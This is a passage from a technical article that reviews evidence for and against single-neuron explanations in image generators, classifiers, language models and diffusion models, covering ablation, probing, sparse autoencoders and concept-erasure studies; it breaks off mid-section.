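Bau and colleagues were right to be cautious about the two kitchens that have large windows while unit 314 is inactive. Other units may have drawn those windows, but several different explanations also fit the two pictures and the unit's other misses.

### How a window can appear without its unit

The simplest explanation is that another unit in layer 5 produces the windows that unit 314 does not. Alternatively, many slightly active units may together produce a window. Unit 314 may also produce only one kind or part of a window, in which case its inactivity in other kitchens is not an error.

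The key unit may also be in another layer. Layer 5 must still carry the information about the window, but it may spread that information over so many units that no small group captures it, even if a single unit in layer 7 does.

Two other explanations don't involve any other unit. The segmentation network may have labeled a pale cupboard as a window. Or the threshold of 8.03 may be too high, so that unit 314 counts as inactive when its activation peaks at 7, even though 7 is enough to produce a window. A high threshold could explain some of the misses, but not pictures in which the unit is completely inactive.

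Each explanation predicts a different result when an experimenter examines or alters the pictures in which unit 314 is silent.

| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling error | People look at the pictures | There is no large window |
| Threshold too high | Ablate unit 314 alone | Most of the window disappears |
| Unit for one kind or part of window | People sort all window pictures by kind, without seeing the activations | The unit is active for some kinds and silent for the others |
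| Substitute unit | Ablate the other 511 units of layer 5 one at a time | One of them removes the window |
| Sum of weak activations | Ablate the same units singly, then in growing groups | Each removes a small share, and the shares add up to the whole window |
| Unit in another layer | Ablate single units in the other layers | One of them removes the window, although no small group in layer 5 does |

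Some of these explanations can be true together. If unit 314 produces only windows above the sink, something else, possibly a substitute unit, must draw the other windows. Sorting the pictures would show why unit 314 is inactive, and ablation would show what draws the window instead. Similarly, one unit in layer 7 might combine many weak signals from layer 5.

These tests are practical to run. Ablating each of the generator's 4,032 inner units in 100 kitchens takes about 400,000 pictures, a third of the number Karakas and colleagues' search of a face generator needs for one attribute. The main weakness of testing one unit at a time is that when two units can substitute for each other, ablating either one alone may change nothing.

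### Redundancy and cooperation

An invented example shows why we cannot tell from accuracy how two units together produce a concept. Units A and B are each on in half of all images, independently of each other, and whether the later layers draw a window depends only on these two units.

If the units are redundant, either one is enough to produce a window, so three quarters of the images have one. A is on in two thirds of those images and never on in images without a window. Its balanced accuracy is (2/3 + 1) / 2, or 0.83, and all its errors are misses.

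Under cooperation, a window requires both units, so a quarter of the images have one. A is on in all of those, but also in a third of the images without a window. A's balanced accuracy is (1 + 2/3) / 2, which is again 0.83, but now all its errors are false alarms.

| | Either unit is enough | A window requires both |
|---|---|---|
| Images with a window | 75% | 25% |
| Balanced accuracy of A | 0.83 | 0.83 |
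| Images with a window after forcing A off | 50% | 0% |
| Images with a window after forcing A on | 100% | 50% |
| Share of windows lost by ablating A | 33% | 100% |
| Share of windows lost by ablating A and B | 100% | 100% |

Ablating A removes a third of the windows under redundancy and all of them under cooperation. The average causal effect, which is the difference between forcing A on and forcing it off, doesn't distinguish the two cases because it is 50 percentage points in both. Bau and colleagues divide this effect by how common windows are, which gives 0.67 for redundancy and 2 for cooperation. These values differ only because windows are rarer under cooperation in this example.

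A more general test compares ablating both units with ablating each alone. Write D for the share of the concept that disappears. Then

D(A and B) − D(A) − D(B)

is 1 − 1/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 under redundancy and 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 under cooperation. It is 0 if each unit simply adds its own part of the window.

The example depends on A and B being independent. If either unit is enough to produce windows but the two are always on together, A predicts windows perfectly, yet ablating A alone removes no windows. Someone who ablated only one unit at a time would wrongly conclude that neither contributes.

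Redundancy and cooperation can also occur in the same group. Suppose three units each contribute 1, and the later layers draw a window whenever the total is at least 2. The window still appears if any one unit is removed, but not if two are.

Unit 314's many misses look more like redundancy than cooperation. But nobody has reported its false-alarm rate, and a unit can be replaceable by other units for some windows and work only in combination with them for others.

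Layer 5 has 130,816 pairs of units, and testing each pair in 100 kitchens would take 13 million pictures. There are far more sets of three or more units, so experimenters first need a way to choose which units to test together.

### Twenty tree units

Dissection suggests that few generators have just one unit for a common piece of furniture. Bau and colleagues (2018) found that 31 of the 512 units in layer 3 of a dining-room generator matched tables or parts of tables. In layer 4 of a living-room generator, 65 of 512 matched sofas. These counts do not show whether the 65 sofa units are interchangeable, each add a part such as an armrest or a cushion, or mostly have no effect on sofas.

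Bau and colleagues (2020) tested whether a group of tree units causes the church generator to draw trees. They ranked the units of layer 4 by IoU with trees and ablated increasingly large sets, starting with the highest-ranked units. Ablating the top 20 removed 53.3% of tree pixels across 10,000 images.

Turning off the 20 units removed slightly more than half of the tree area, a large effect for 4% of the layer's units. General damage to the images is an unlikely explanation, because the buildings stayed the same and the images looked about as realistic as before. The other 492 units can still produce trees, though the remaining trees were fewer and smaller. The average loss of tree area doesn't show whether the 20 units duplicate one another, work together or each add a share.

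Removing a tree often exposed the walls and windows behind it. Bau and colleagues suggest that the generator had computed more detail than the final picture needed. This could lower the measured accuracy of a window unit. If the unit is active where a tree later hides the window, the prediction counts as a false alarm, even though the generator did compute a window there.

*What One Neuron Knows*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, reported the 53.3% as the effect of removing "a single unit associated with trees". It also wrongly implied that the trees came from a kitchen generator. The first mistake matters more because it presents evidence about a set of 20 units as evidence for a single-neuron explanation. The article also suggested that networks do not always use distributed representations, in which many neurons together represent an object, but the tree experiment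 cannot support that.

### Searching for the best set

Ranking by IoU selects the units that best match trees, which may not be the units that produce them. In 2018, Bau and colleagues searched directly for a set with a large average causal effect. They could not try every set of 20, because 512 units allow about 4 × 10³⁵ of them. Instead, they gave each unit u a weight αᵤ between 0 and 1, which controls how strongly the experiment changes that unit:

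activation after partial ablation = (1 − αᵤ) rᵤ

activation after partial insertion = αᵤ kᵤ + (1 − αᵤ) rᵤ

Here rᵤ is the unit's ordinary activation and kᵤ is its high value for the concept. If the weight is 0.3, ablation reduces the activation to 70% of rᵤ, and insertion moves it 30% of the way from rᵤ to kᵤ.

The search then adjusts all 512 weights in small steps to minimise

−(average causal effect) + λ‖α‖,

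where ‖α‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and λ determines how heavily the search penalises large weights. Each weight starts in proportion to the unit's IoU with the concept, with the best match at 1. At the end, Bau and colleagues keep the 20 largest weights and set the other 492 to zero.

This design should help the search find redundant units. Before multiplying by λ, the penalty is 1 for full weight on one unit and 1.41, instead of 2, for full weight on two, so it does not strongly favour dropping one of two interchangeable units. The starting weights also help. If either of two units is enough to produce the concept and both are fully active, slightly weakening one may leave the picture unchanged, which gives the search no information about whether that unit matters. Starting with both units partly ablated avoids this.

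For trees, the sets this search found had a stronger causal effect than sets chosen by IoU. How well a unit matches a concept therefore only imperfectly predicts whether it helps produce the concept, although the two methods may pick many of the same units. Since the 53.3% came from an IoU ranking, the best possible set of 20 units would probably remove more trees.

Bau and colleagues use 20 units as a convention so that they can compare concepts and generators on equal terms. The number is not an estimate of how many units it takes to draw a tree. Their image-editing tool also uses 20 units for each concept.

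### Tables that resist removal

Bau and colleagues (2018) used the search to find five sets of 20 units in a generator that draws conference rooms, one set each for people, curtains, windows, tables and chairs. They ablated each set in 1,000 pictures. This removed most of the people, curtains and windows. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser but rarely disappeared.

How hard an object was to remove also depended on the type of room. Windows were as hard to remove from bedrooms as tables and chairs were from conference rooms. Bau and colleagues suggest that the difficulty depends on how optional the generator has learned an object to be. A conference room needs chairs, and building codes require bedrooms to have windows, so the generator may have learned to include these objects whatever else is in the room.

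A simpler possibility is that 20 units are not enough. If the conference-room generator had 31 table units, as the dining-room generator does, ablating 20 would leave 11 active. Ablating larger sets would help separate the two explanations. If the tables vanish once 40 units are off, the generator was probably just using more than 20 units to draw them. If they persist until ablation ruins the whole room, the later layers may be generating the tables from the rest of the scene.

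Researchers can also test a set of units by switching off all the others. Bau and colleagues (2020) did this with the scene classifier VGG-16, whose four most important units for recognising ski resorts match snow, mountains, houses and trees. The table gives the classifier's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes, where guessing would be right half the time.

| Units of the last convolutional layer left on | Accuracy for ski resorts |
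|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% |
| All except the 4 most important | 64.0% |
| All except the 20 most important | 53.5% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% |

Across all 365 types of scene, ablating the 20 most important units for a scene reduced accuracy on that scene to 53.0% on average. Keeping only those 20 units reduced accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. A small set of units is therefore necessary and nearly sufficient for this classifier to recognise one type of scene, but no single unit is.

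The tree experiment is less conclusive, because trees remained after the ablation and Bau and colleagues did not report what the 20 tree units could produce alone. Switching off the other 492 units would probably be uninformative, since there might be no recognisable churchyard left to put a tree in. Activating the tree units while generating ordinary pictures is a better test of whether they are sufficient to produce trees.

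### Predicting from several units at once

Reading the activations of several units together takes less compute than ablating the units, and it shows how much predictive information a single-neuron explanation leaves out. *Net2Vec* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018) measured this in image classifiers, mainly AlexNet, using the labelled photographs from the original dissection work.

For each unit k, they marked the positions where its activation was in its top 0.5%. They then gave every unit a weight wₖ and calculated

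σ(Σ wₖ · onₖ),

where onₖ is 1 if unit k is above its threshold at that position and 0 otherwise. The function σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and a value above 0.5 means that the position shows the concept. Fong and Vedaldi learned the weights from one set of photographs and tested them on another. They also trained classifiers to predict whether a concept was anywhere in the photograph, using each unit's average activation.

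The table shows the percentage of concepts for which the combination did at least as well as the best single unit. This percentage includes ties, so the percentage with an improvement may be slightly lower.

| AlexNet layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locating the concept | 91.6% | 86.8% | 84.0% | 82.3% | 75.7% |
| Predicting whether it is in the photograph | 87.8% | 90.2% | 85.0% | 87.9% | 88.1% |

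The exceptions are weak evidence for single-neuron explanations, because most seem to come from too little training data. Of the 133 concepts whose presence the layer 5 combination predicted worse than a single unit did, 103 had at most 20 positive training examples. When the task was to locate concepts, very small objects also led to exceptions.

Fong and Vedaldi report that combinations of units did two to four times as well as single units in networks trained with labels, and five to six times as well in networks trained without them. These ratios must refer mainly to IoU, since accuracy cannot rise fivefold from 50%. The kitchen generator also learned without labels, so it may spread each concept over more units than a classifier trained with labels does, although its training task was very different.

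The number of units a combination needs depends on the concept and the task. For locating concepts in layer 5, performance peaked at 8 units for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. For predicting whether a concept was present, scenes needed about 15 units and most other categories levelled off by 50. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) later used single units, 16-unit combinations and combinations of all units as baselines.

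Fong and Vedaldi also found many misses like those of unit 314. The best unit for dogs had an IoU of 0 on many photographs of dogs, often because no activation was above the threshold. An IoU calculated over all the photographs can hide these misses, because the photographs in which the unit does well make up for the others. Combinations of units produced useful outlines even for most of the difficult photographs they examined.

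The same method could show how much information about large windows is missing from unit 314. If adding one more unit from layer 5 raised the accuracy from 78.2% to nearly 100%, unit 314 would probably have a substitute or a partner. A slow rise as 50 units were added would suggest that the information is spread across many units. The method would still not show which units draw the window. In the example with A and B, reading both units gives perfect accuracy whether either unit alone is enough to produce the window or both are needed.

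### Three neurons for "social security"

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, used sparse probes to study over 100 properties of text in seven language models. They started with up to 256 neurons and repeatedly dropped those with the smallest weights until one was left, measuring at each stage how well the probe predicted the property.

Their clearest example of a useful combination involves the phrase "social security". Three neurons in the same layer are active on the phrase and mostly inactive on phrases that contain only one of the two words. Each is also active on many unrelated inputs, sometimes more strongly, but those inputs differ between neurons. Adding the three activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from everything else in the test.

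Other properties required far more neurons. A probe for false statements improved as it used more neurons, up to about 1,024, where it reached 90% accuracy in the best layer. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that it detected a general response to unexpected text rather than falsehood itself.

When one neuron predicts a property poorly and several predict it well, there are at least three possible reasons:

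- The property is a union of narrower ones. "Athlete" might combine separate neurons for baseball players, footballers and so on, with one active at a time.
- The property is an intersection. "Living female soccer player" might combine neurons for living people, women and soccer.
- The neurons are in superposition, meaning that the layer represents more features than it has neurons. Each neuron then takes part in several unrelated features, as with "social security".

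Checking which neurons are active together can distinguish a union from superposition, because a union usually activates only one neuron for each example. Superposition and an intersection both activate several neurons at once, so to tell them apart a researcher must look at what else activates each neuron. The neurons in an intersection should each have a clear meaning, such as "woman", while neurons in superposition each respond to unrelated things.

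If separate units represented different kinds of window, the concept of a window would be their union. It could instead be the intersection of a unit for glass and a unit for openings in walls, and then neither would be a window unit.

The number of neurons a probe needs can differ from the number the model uses. If two neurons carry the same information, a sparse probe may select only one, even if both affect the output. Gurnee and colleagues recommend removing the selected neurons and repeating the search to find such duplicates.

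They also tried ablating neurons that predicted facts about people, such as their occupation, and found very little effect on the model's answers. This could mean that other neurons provided the same information, or that the model had computed the fact earlier and these neurons only responded to it. Ablating a neuron that was active on French text raised the prediction error on that text by 8% in a model with about 12,000 neurons, but by only 0.2% in one with about 524,000. Larger models may have more backup neurons, or each neuron may do a smaller part of the task.

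*In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) gives a similar reason to look beyond single neurons. It notes that a network with more independent concepts than neurons cannot give every concept a fully separate direction, so several neurons often encode one concept and one neuron often encodes several. This could also be true of the kitchen generator, whose layer 5 has only 512 units for all the objects, parts, materials and colours in a kitchen.

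*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) studied the neurons of sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that re-express a language model's activations as many features, only a few of which are active at once. It examined 120 pairs of neurons that were active together at least five times as often as chance would predict. In one reported case, a language model found nothing in common between the two neurons, but the text that activated both formed a clear concept. For 6 of the pairs, the text that activated both neurons had no pattern that anyone could describe, even when the two were active together 18 times as often as chance would predict.

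## Doing the same tests on text-to-image diffusion models

The kitchen generator draws a picture in one pass, so each unit has one feature map per picture. A diffusion model starts from random noise and runs the same network many times, removing a little noise each time. Versions 1 and 2 of Stable Diffusion, a widely used family of text-to-image models, typically need tens of steps, for example 50, according to *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026). SDXL Turbo, a faster related model, needs one to four.

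The network also receives a text prompt. Its cross-attention layers calculate how relevant each word is to each position in the picture, then pass on a mix of information from the words, weighted by relevance. Each of these layers does this using three grids of trained weights, called the query, key and value matrices.

In a text-to-image diffusion model, a unit's activation a(p, t, z, c) depends on the position p, the step t, the starting noise z and the prompt c. In the kitchen generator it depended only on p and z. A unit with a 16×16 feature map has 256 activations per picture there, but 12,800 in a diffusion model that takes 50 steps.

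### Choices in repeating the window test

Anyone repeating the window test would have to choose one of the 50 denoising steps. At step 1 the network receives pure noise, but at step 45 it receives a nearly finished picture. Bau and colleagues could argue that unit 381 was not detecting lamp shades, because the picture did not exist yet. That argument fails for late steps, where a unit may respond to a window that earlier steps drew. Using the highest activation over all 50 steps would mix early and late steps and give the unit 50 chances to cross the threshold by accident.

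Another problem is that the prompt alone can predict what the model draws. Suppose 800 pictures come from the prompt "a kitchen with a large window" and 800 from "a kitchen", and the model draws large windows in 95% of the first group and 20% of the second. Predicting large windows from the prompt alone would give a balanced accuracy of 88%, well above unit 314's 78.2%, without looking inside the network. A unit that responded only to the word "window" would do just as well. A better test uses the same prompt for every picture and changes only the noise.

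Many diffusion models run the network twice at each step, once with the prompt and once without, and exaggerate the difference between the results. In the run without the prompt, the text can affect a unit only indirectly, through the partly drawn picture that both runs receive, which the prompt has already influenced.

Researchers also use "unit" or "neuron" for very different things, and some of them cannot be tested as predictors at all.

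| What "unit" means | Does it have an activation for each picture? | What an experimenter can test |
|---|---|---|
| A neuron in a feed-forward layer, which processes each position separately | Yes, at every step and position | Prediction and causation |
| A single attention weight | No, it is the same for every picture | Causation only |
| A whole linear layer, meaning one matrix of weights | Only as a summary of many activations | Both, but coarsely |
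| A learned feature, meaning a combination of neurons | Yes, at every step and position | Prediction and causation |

An ablation also requires choosing the denoising steps at which to turn the unit off. The model may still draw the window in later steps if the unit is off only at step 1, but small side effects can build up if it is off at all 50.

### Van Gogh and the dog

Some earlier studies of diffusion models reported very localised concepts. *Cones* (2023) described small clusters of "concept neurons" for particular subjects, and *NeMo* (2024) linked neurons to training images that a model had memorised. In some cases a single neuron was enough to account for a memorised image. This is weak evidence that a single neuron could account for "dog", which covers many breeds, poses and styles rather than one specific picture.

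Mansi, Kori and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning*, tested larger groups of units in Stable Diffusion 1.5. They wanted to stop the model from drawing chosen concepts, so they first looked for the weights that mattered most to each concept. They generated pictures from prompts naming the concept and scored how well each picture matched its prompt, using a separate model called CLIP. For each weight θ in the query, key and value matrices, they then calculated

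g = |∂(CLIP score) / ∂θ|,

which is how strongly a tiny change in that weight would affect the score. They selected a weight if its average g was more than two standard deviations above the mean. The search used as few as five examples of a concept.

Mansi and colleagues found 23 units for Van Gogh's style and 14 for dogs. Switching off the 23 removed the style but also made pictures of unrelated subjects worse, including one of a realistic man. When they switched off the 14 dog units, the model could still draw dogs. They conclude that these units hold information about dogs but that the rest of the network holds much of it too.

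The dog result counts against a single-neuron explanation, since even 14 units together were not necessary. But it does not show that the information is spread over the whole network, because the search may have missed the most important units. A gradient measures the effect of changing a unit slightly, not of switching it off, so it can miss units that can substitute for each other.

The Van Gogh result is also hard to interpret. The evidence is a set of example pictures, with no count of how often the style disappeared and no comparison with 23 random units. Since unrelated pictures got worse too, general damage may explain part of the effect. A painting style depends on texture across the whole picture, so it may be easier to disrupt than a dog, which is still recognisable even in a poor picture.

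The size of these units is unclear. Mansi and colleagues define a concept neuron as a single weight, and report that thresholds of one, two and three standard deviations select 34, 15 and 7 of them. But the key and value matrices alone contain about 19 million weights. If the gradients followed a bell curve, hundreds of thousands of weights would pass the threshold of two standard deviations. Either a few weights had enormous gradients, or the counts refer to something larger, such as attention heads (groups of weights that work together), for which the paper plots average gradients.

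Mansi and colleagues had more success retraining the selected weights than switching them off. They repeated the search after every update because the set of important weights kept changing. After ten updates aimed at Van Gogh's style, a score for the presence of the style fell from 0.883 to 0.183 across 300 prompts, and the score for other things in the prompts fell from 0.933 to 0.817. In a separate test without a penalty for harming other concepts, removing dogs also damaged the model's drawings of cats, but not of mountains or rocks. Dogs and cats therefore seem to share some of the weights that this method changes.

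### Forty concepts and their shared layers

In *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) also use "neuron", but to mean a whole linear layer. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 264 of these. Their method imitates brain-scanning studies that compare a person's brain activity during a task with activity at rest.

1. Run the model with a prompt such as "parachute", and again with an empty prompt, using the same 60 random seeds.
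2. At each step, summarise each layer's activity as one number, ψ(output) − ψ(input).
3. Average these numbers over the 60 seeds, which gives each layer one curve over time for the prompt and another for the empty prompt.
4. Select the layer if the two curves have no statistically significant rank correlation.

The summary ψ first discards values that are almost exactly zero. If it discards none, it reduces to

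ψ(h) = Σ|hₙ| / √(Σhₙ²),

where h₁, h₂ and so on are the layer's input or output values. This is 1 when a single value is active and √N when N values are equally active. It therefore measures how evenly activity is spread within a layer, not how strong it is.

The selection rule can miss relevant layers and select irrelevant ones. If a layer's number at every step were twice as high with the prompt "parachute" as with an empty prompt, the ranking of the steps would be the same, so the method would not select that layer. A layer with a flat, noisy curve might show no correlation by accident and be selected. Because the comparison is with an empty prompt, some selected layers may also respond to prompts in general rather than to parachutes.

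The method selected six layers for parachutes and six for churches. Li and colleagues then applied it to 40 concepts in seven categories and compared the selected sets using Jaccard similarity:

J(A, B) = (layers in both sets) / (layers in either set).

This is the same calculation as IoU, with layers instead of pixels. The building concepts had fairly similar sets, but some pairs of concepts from different categories also reached 0.71. Two sets of six layers that share five have a similarity of 5/7, or about 0.71. Two random sets of six would usually share none.

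For comparison, Li and colleagues checked how stable the parachute set was by repeating the search with fewer seeds. Sets found with one seed had an average similarity of 0.20 to the 60-seed set. With 50 seeds, the average was 0.83, ranging from 0.67 to 1 over three orderings of the seeds. The 0.83 average overstates the stability because those 50 seeds were among the 60. So two different concepts can have sets about as similar as two searches for the same concept.

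This is strong evidence that the selected layers are not specific to one concept, but weak evidence about individual neurons. A layer can contain over a thousand neurons, and two concepts could depend on entirely different neurons in the same layer.

Li and colleagues also changed the selected layers and measured the effect on six concepts, including churches, parachutes and Van Gogh's style. In the table, a higher CLIP score means the pictures match 200 ordinary captions better.

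| Change to the model | Pictures in which a detector did not find the concept | CLIP score for ordinary captions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 25.8 |
| Set the selected layers' weights to zero | 88% | 21.5 |
| Replace the selected layers' outputs with those for an empty prompt | 83% | 17.5 |
| Retrain the selected layers | 97% | 24.6 |
| Retrain the same number of random layers | 67% | 25.1 |
| Retrain random layers with about as many weights | 74% | 25.2 |

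Zeroing the selected layers removed most instances of the concepts, but it also made ordinary pictures match their captions less well. Without results for zeroing random layers, it is hard to tell how much of the removal depended on which layers were chosen. For retraining, which does have this control, random layers achieved roughly two thirds to three quarters of the improvement seen with the selected layers, so choosing the right layers helped, but much of the effect came from the retraining itself.

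### Building new units from combinations of neurons

If concepts share neurons, a researcher can look for combinations of neurons that separate the concepts better. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) argues that the relations between neurons matter. In one experiment, a small rotation of a whole layer's key and value weights clearly changed what the model drew for "cat", while independent rotations of each neuron's weights damaged the entire picture. The experiment covers only one concept, but it suggests that a neuron's role depends on the others around it.

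A common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, which learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a few features at a time. If x is the list of activations at one position, the autoencoder calculates

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b)) and x̂ = W_dec z + b,

where z holds the feature activations and TopK keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the weights W_enc and W_dec and the constants b to make the rebuilt list x̂ as close as possible to x. Each feature adds a fixed combination of neuron activations, and its value in z determines how much of that combination to add.

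Suppose windows activate neurons A and B, while lamps activate only A. Predicting windows from neuron A would then give false alarms on images with lamps but no windows. An autoencoder could learn one feature for "A and B" and another for "A alone", so that each feature matched one object.

In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on activations from four parts of SDXL Turbo, collected over 1.5 million prompts. Their best versions have 5,120 features each, with 160 active at any position. Every feature has a 16×16 map, the same size as the maps in layer 5 of the kitchen generator, so dissection could work on these features in much the same way.

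### How well features predict

The closest result to the window test comes from Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*. They trained sparse autoencoders on a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that draws 20 kinds of object in 50 styles. To choose features for an object, they gave feature i the score

mᵢ(with) / Σ m(with) − mᵢ(without) / Σ m(without),

where m is a feature's average activation on pictures with or without the object and each sum covers all features. A high score means that the feature accounts for a larger share of the total activation when the object is there. On average they selected 1.9 features per object.

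Cywiński and Deja then used these features to predict which object a picture would show. Their classifier found the five most similar examples in a collection and based its prediction on their labels. The two researchers took the features from the run without the prompt, to exclude the direct influence of the text, and report high accuracy at most steps.

This doesn't test single features, though. If the classifier reads the features selected for all 20 objects, it uses about 38. The same dataset was also used for both selection and classification, which could make the accuracy too high. Equally large sets of random features did much better than guessing, so a good deal of information about the objects lies outside the selected features.

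Cywiński and Deja give the accuracies for telling 20 objects apart as curves over the steps. Neither their main results nor those of Surkov and colleagues, Mansi and colleagues, or Li and colleagues include the balanced accuracy of one feature at a fixed threshold, or the overlap between its activations with and without an object. These studies therefore provide no direct counterpart to unit 314's 78.2%, though someone may have measured one elsewhere.

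### How well features control

Cywiński and Deja also used the selected features to remove objects and styles. When a selected feature was more active than usual, they multiplied its activation by a negative number. This is stronger than ablation, because it pushes the activations in the opposite direction instead of only removing the feature's contribution.

| What they removed | Pictures no longer classified as the target | Other concepts of the same kind still recognised | Concepts of the other kind still recognised |
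|---|---|---|---|
| A style | 96.8% | 98.7% | 98.1% |
| An object | 84.2% | 90.1% | 76.8% |

The method removed styles more reliably than objects and with fewer side effects, and the researchers had to tune its settings for each object. The Van Gogh and dog ablations also suggest this difference between styles and objects.

Later evaluations disagree about the side effects. When Li and colleagues used SAeUron to remove Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.4, it removed the style from every picture, but it also removed apples, cups, sofas, bicycles and dogs that the prompts asked for. Mansi and colleagues used SAeUron to remove nudity and report much milder effects: the CLIP score for ordinary prompts fell only from 31.3 to 30.9. Different targets, different settings or a mismatch between the autoencoder and the model may each explain part of the disagreement. SAeUron's selectivity in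 one setup is therefore a poor guide to its selectivity in another.

Surkov and colleagues compared features with neurons. They used 296 pairs of pictures generated from prompts that differed in one respect, such as "pig" and "bunny". The pairs covered nine categories, including changes of object, colour and style. For each pair, they moved the most relevant features from one picture's computation into the other's, then did the same with individual feed-forward neurons. Each part of the network has 51,200 of these neurons. A good edit made the picture fit the other prompt better while changing as little else as possible.

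Features did better than neurons in every category except deleting an object, where the object often reappeared elsewhere in the picture. But these edits moved sets of features, in some cases 160 at once. Copying all the activations in the relevant region, without dividing them into units, was also highly effective. Moving more features brought the results closer to those of this method, so the success of a large set is little evidence that each feature controls a concept. Turning on single features produced recognisable changes in the example pictures, but the benchmark does not measure how often that works.

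*SAEmnesia* (2025) argues that SAeUron may spread one concept over several features because its autoencoder learns without concept labels. *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (2026) uses labels and gives each concept its own block of features for the text that enters Stable Diffusion 3.5, but edits using these features still changed other parts of the picture.

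*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) also steers pictures through features of the text encoder, the part of Stable Diffusion that processes the prompt. These features activate identically for every picture made from the same prompt, so they cannot predict which of 1,600 pictures of "a kitchen" will have large windows.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *D-Scope* that interpreting a feature does not establish that it can control generation. They find features whose most strongly activating image patches match a description, then add each feature to a chosen region at different strengths while keeping the other generation conditions fixed.

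SDXL Turbo would be convenient for testing whether one feature both predicts and controls what the model draws. In its one-step mode, each feature has a single map per picture, and it can't be detecting a window from an earlier step because there are no earlier steps. An experimenter could generate pictures of kitchens from one prompt, choose the best window feature by IoU on half of them, and measure its balanced accuracy and overlap on the rest. Removing and adding the same feature in those remaining pictures would then test whether it helps draw the windows it predicts.

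## Judging a single-neuron explanation of a network's behaviour

A feature in SDXL Turbo could both predict and produce windows without being the reason a given picture has one. To explain a network's behaviour by a single neuron is to claim that the network produced a particular output because of that unit, and would have produced something else had the unit been in a different state. Image classifiers are good for testing such claims because they choose from a fixed list of labels and every answer is right or wrong.

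### What four units do for ski resorts

Ablations by Bau and colleagues showed that the scene classifier VGG-16 relies on a small group of units to recognise ski resorts. The intact classifier is 31.4 points better than guessing at this task. Removing the four most important units eliminates 55% of that advantage, and removing the top 20 eliminates 89%. Keeping only those 20 preserves 88% of it. Other scenes follow the same pattern.

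The damage is also specific to ski resorts. Removing the 20 ski-resort units lowered the network's accuracy at choosing among all 365 labels only from 53.3% to 52.6%. Accuracy fell to 2.1% when only those 20 units were kept.

An explanation of these decisions therefore has to include a set of units. Even the top four units for ski resort match snow, mountains, houses and trees, not ski resorts. "The network classified the image as a ski resort because its snow unit was on" leaves out whatever separates a ski resort from a glacier. Each of the 365 classes has its own top 20, giving 7,300 places for 512 units. The average unit is therefore in the top 20 for about 14 classes, so knowing that it is on narrows down the class but doesn't determine it.

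Bau and colleagues also found that the units in this classifier that are important to many classes match concepts best, while units important to one class or none are harder to interpret. This is nearly the opposite of what we would expect if the classifier relied on grandmother cells.

The same units help to describe the network's mistakes, and again the explanation involves several units at once. Bau and colleagues altered a photograph of a ski resort so slightly that people could not see the difference, but the classifier now called it a bedroom. The change lowered the activity of the snow, mountain, house and tree units and raised that of the bed, head and sofa units. Across 1,000 such attacks, the units that changed most were those most important to the old and new labels.

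### The dispute over selective units

A network does not necessarily depend more on a unit that is more selective. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) tested this relationship in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* by removing units one at a time from three image classifiers. They measured selectivity with the formula that Gale and colleagues later called CCMAS, which compares a unit's mean activation on the class that activates it most with its mean activation on all the others.

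In a small network that classifies handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In a much larger ImageNet classifier, removing selective units did no more harm than removing others.

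Morcos and colleagues also found that networks trained to memorise random labels lost accuracy much faster as units were removed than networks trained on correct labels. Among 200 networks with the same design and the same correctly labelled data, the five that did best on new images lost less accuracy when units were removed than the five that did worst. Networks that relied more on individual units therefore tended to perform worse. Morcos and colleagues warned that studying highly selective units could give a misleading picture of how networks work.

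Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy can hide large losses in individual classes. They removed a unit that matches beds from an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. A loss of 23 points in one class out of 365 lowers the average by just 0.06 points. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the same layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points.

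Picking the worst-hit of 365 classes exaggerates the damage somewhat, because some class will always lose a few images by chance. Zhou and colleagues controlled for this by removing random directions, each a mixture of all the units in the layer. Removing a random direction hurt the worst-hit class less than removing a unit did, which means that much of the class-specific damage is real.

They also tested whether a unit's concept could predict which class would be harmed most by removing the unit. A simple classifier given the unit's match with each concept picked the right class 39% of the time, which is far better than guessing among 365 classes but still wrong for most units. So a label such as "bed" is a useful but unreliable hint about which decisions depend on a unit.

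Zhou and colleagues point out that the two sets of results are compatible, because one concerns overall accuracy and the other particular classes. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found that, within one network, some units mattered to most classes, some to a few, and some to none.

The reply shows that one unit can be a cause of particular decisions, but not that the unit is enough to explain them. If the network initially recognised half of all bedrooms, about its average for a class, a 15-point drop would leave 70% of those correct answers. Zhou and colleagues had to remove the five units whose loss most reduced a class's accuracy to lower it by about 28 points, and ten to lower it by more than 40. Removing random units instead had almost no effect.

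### Networks trained to be less selective

Removing a unit shows how much a finished network depends on it, but the network might have learned to do without such units. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested this by changing the quantity that training minimises to

classification loss − α × (mean selectivity of the units).

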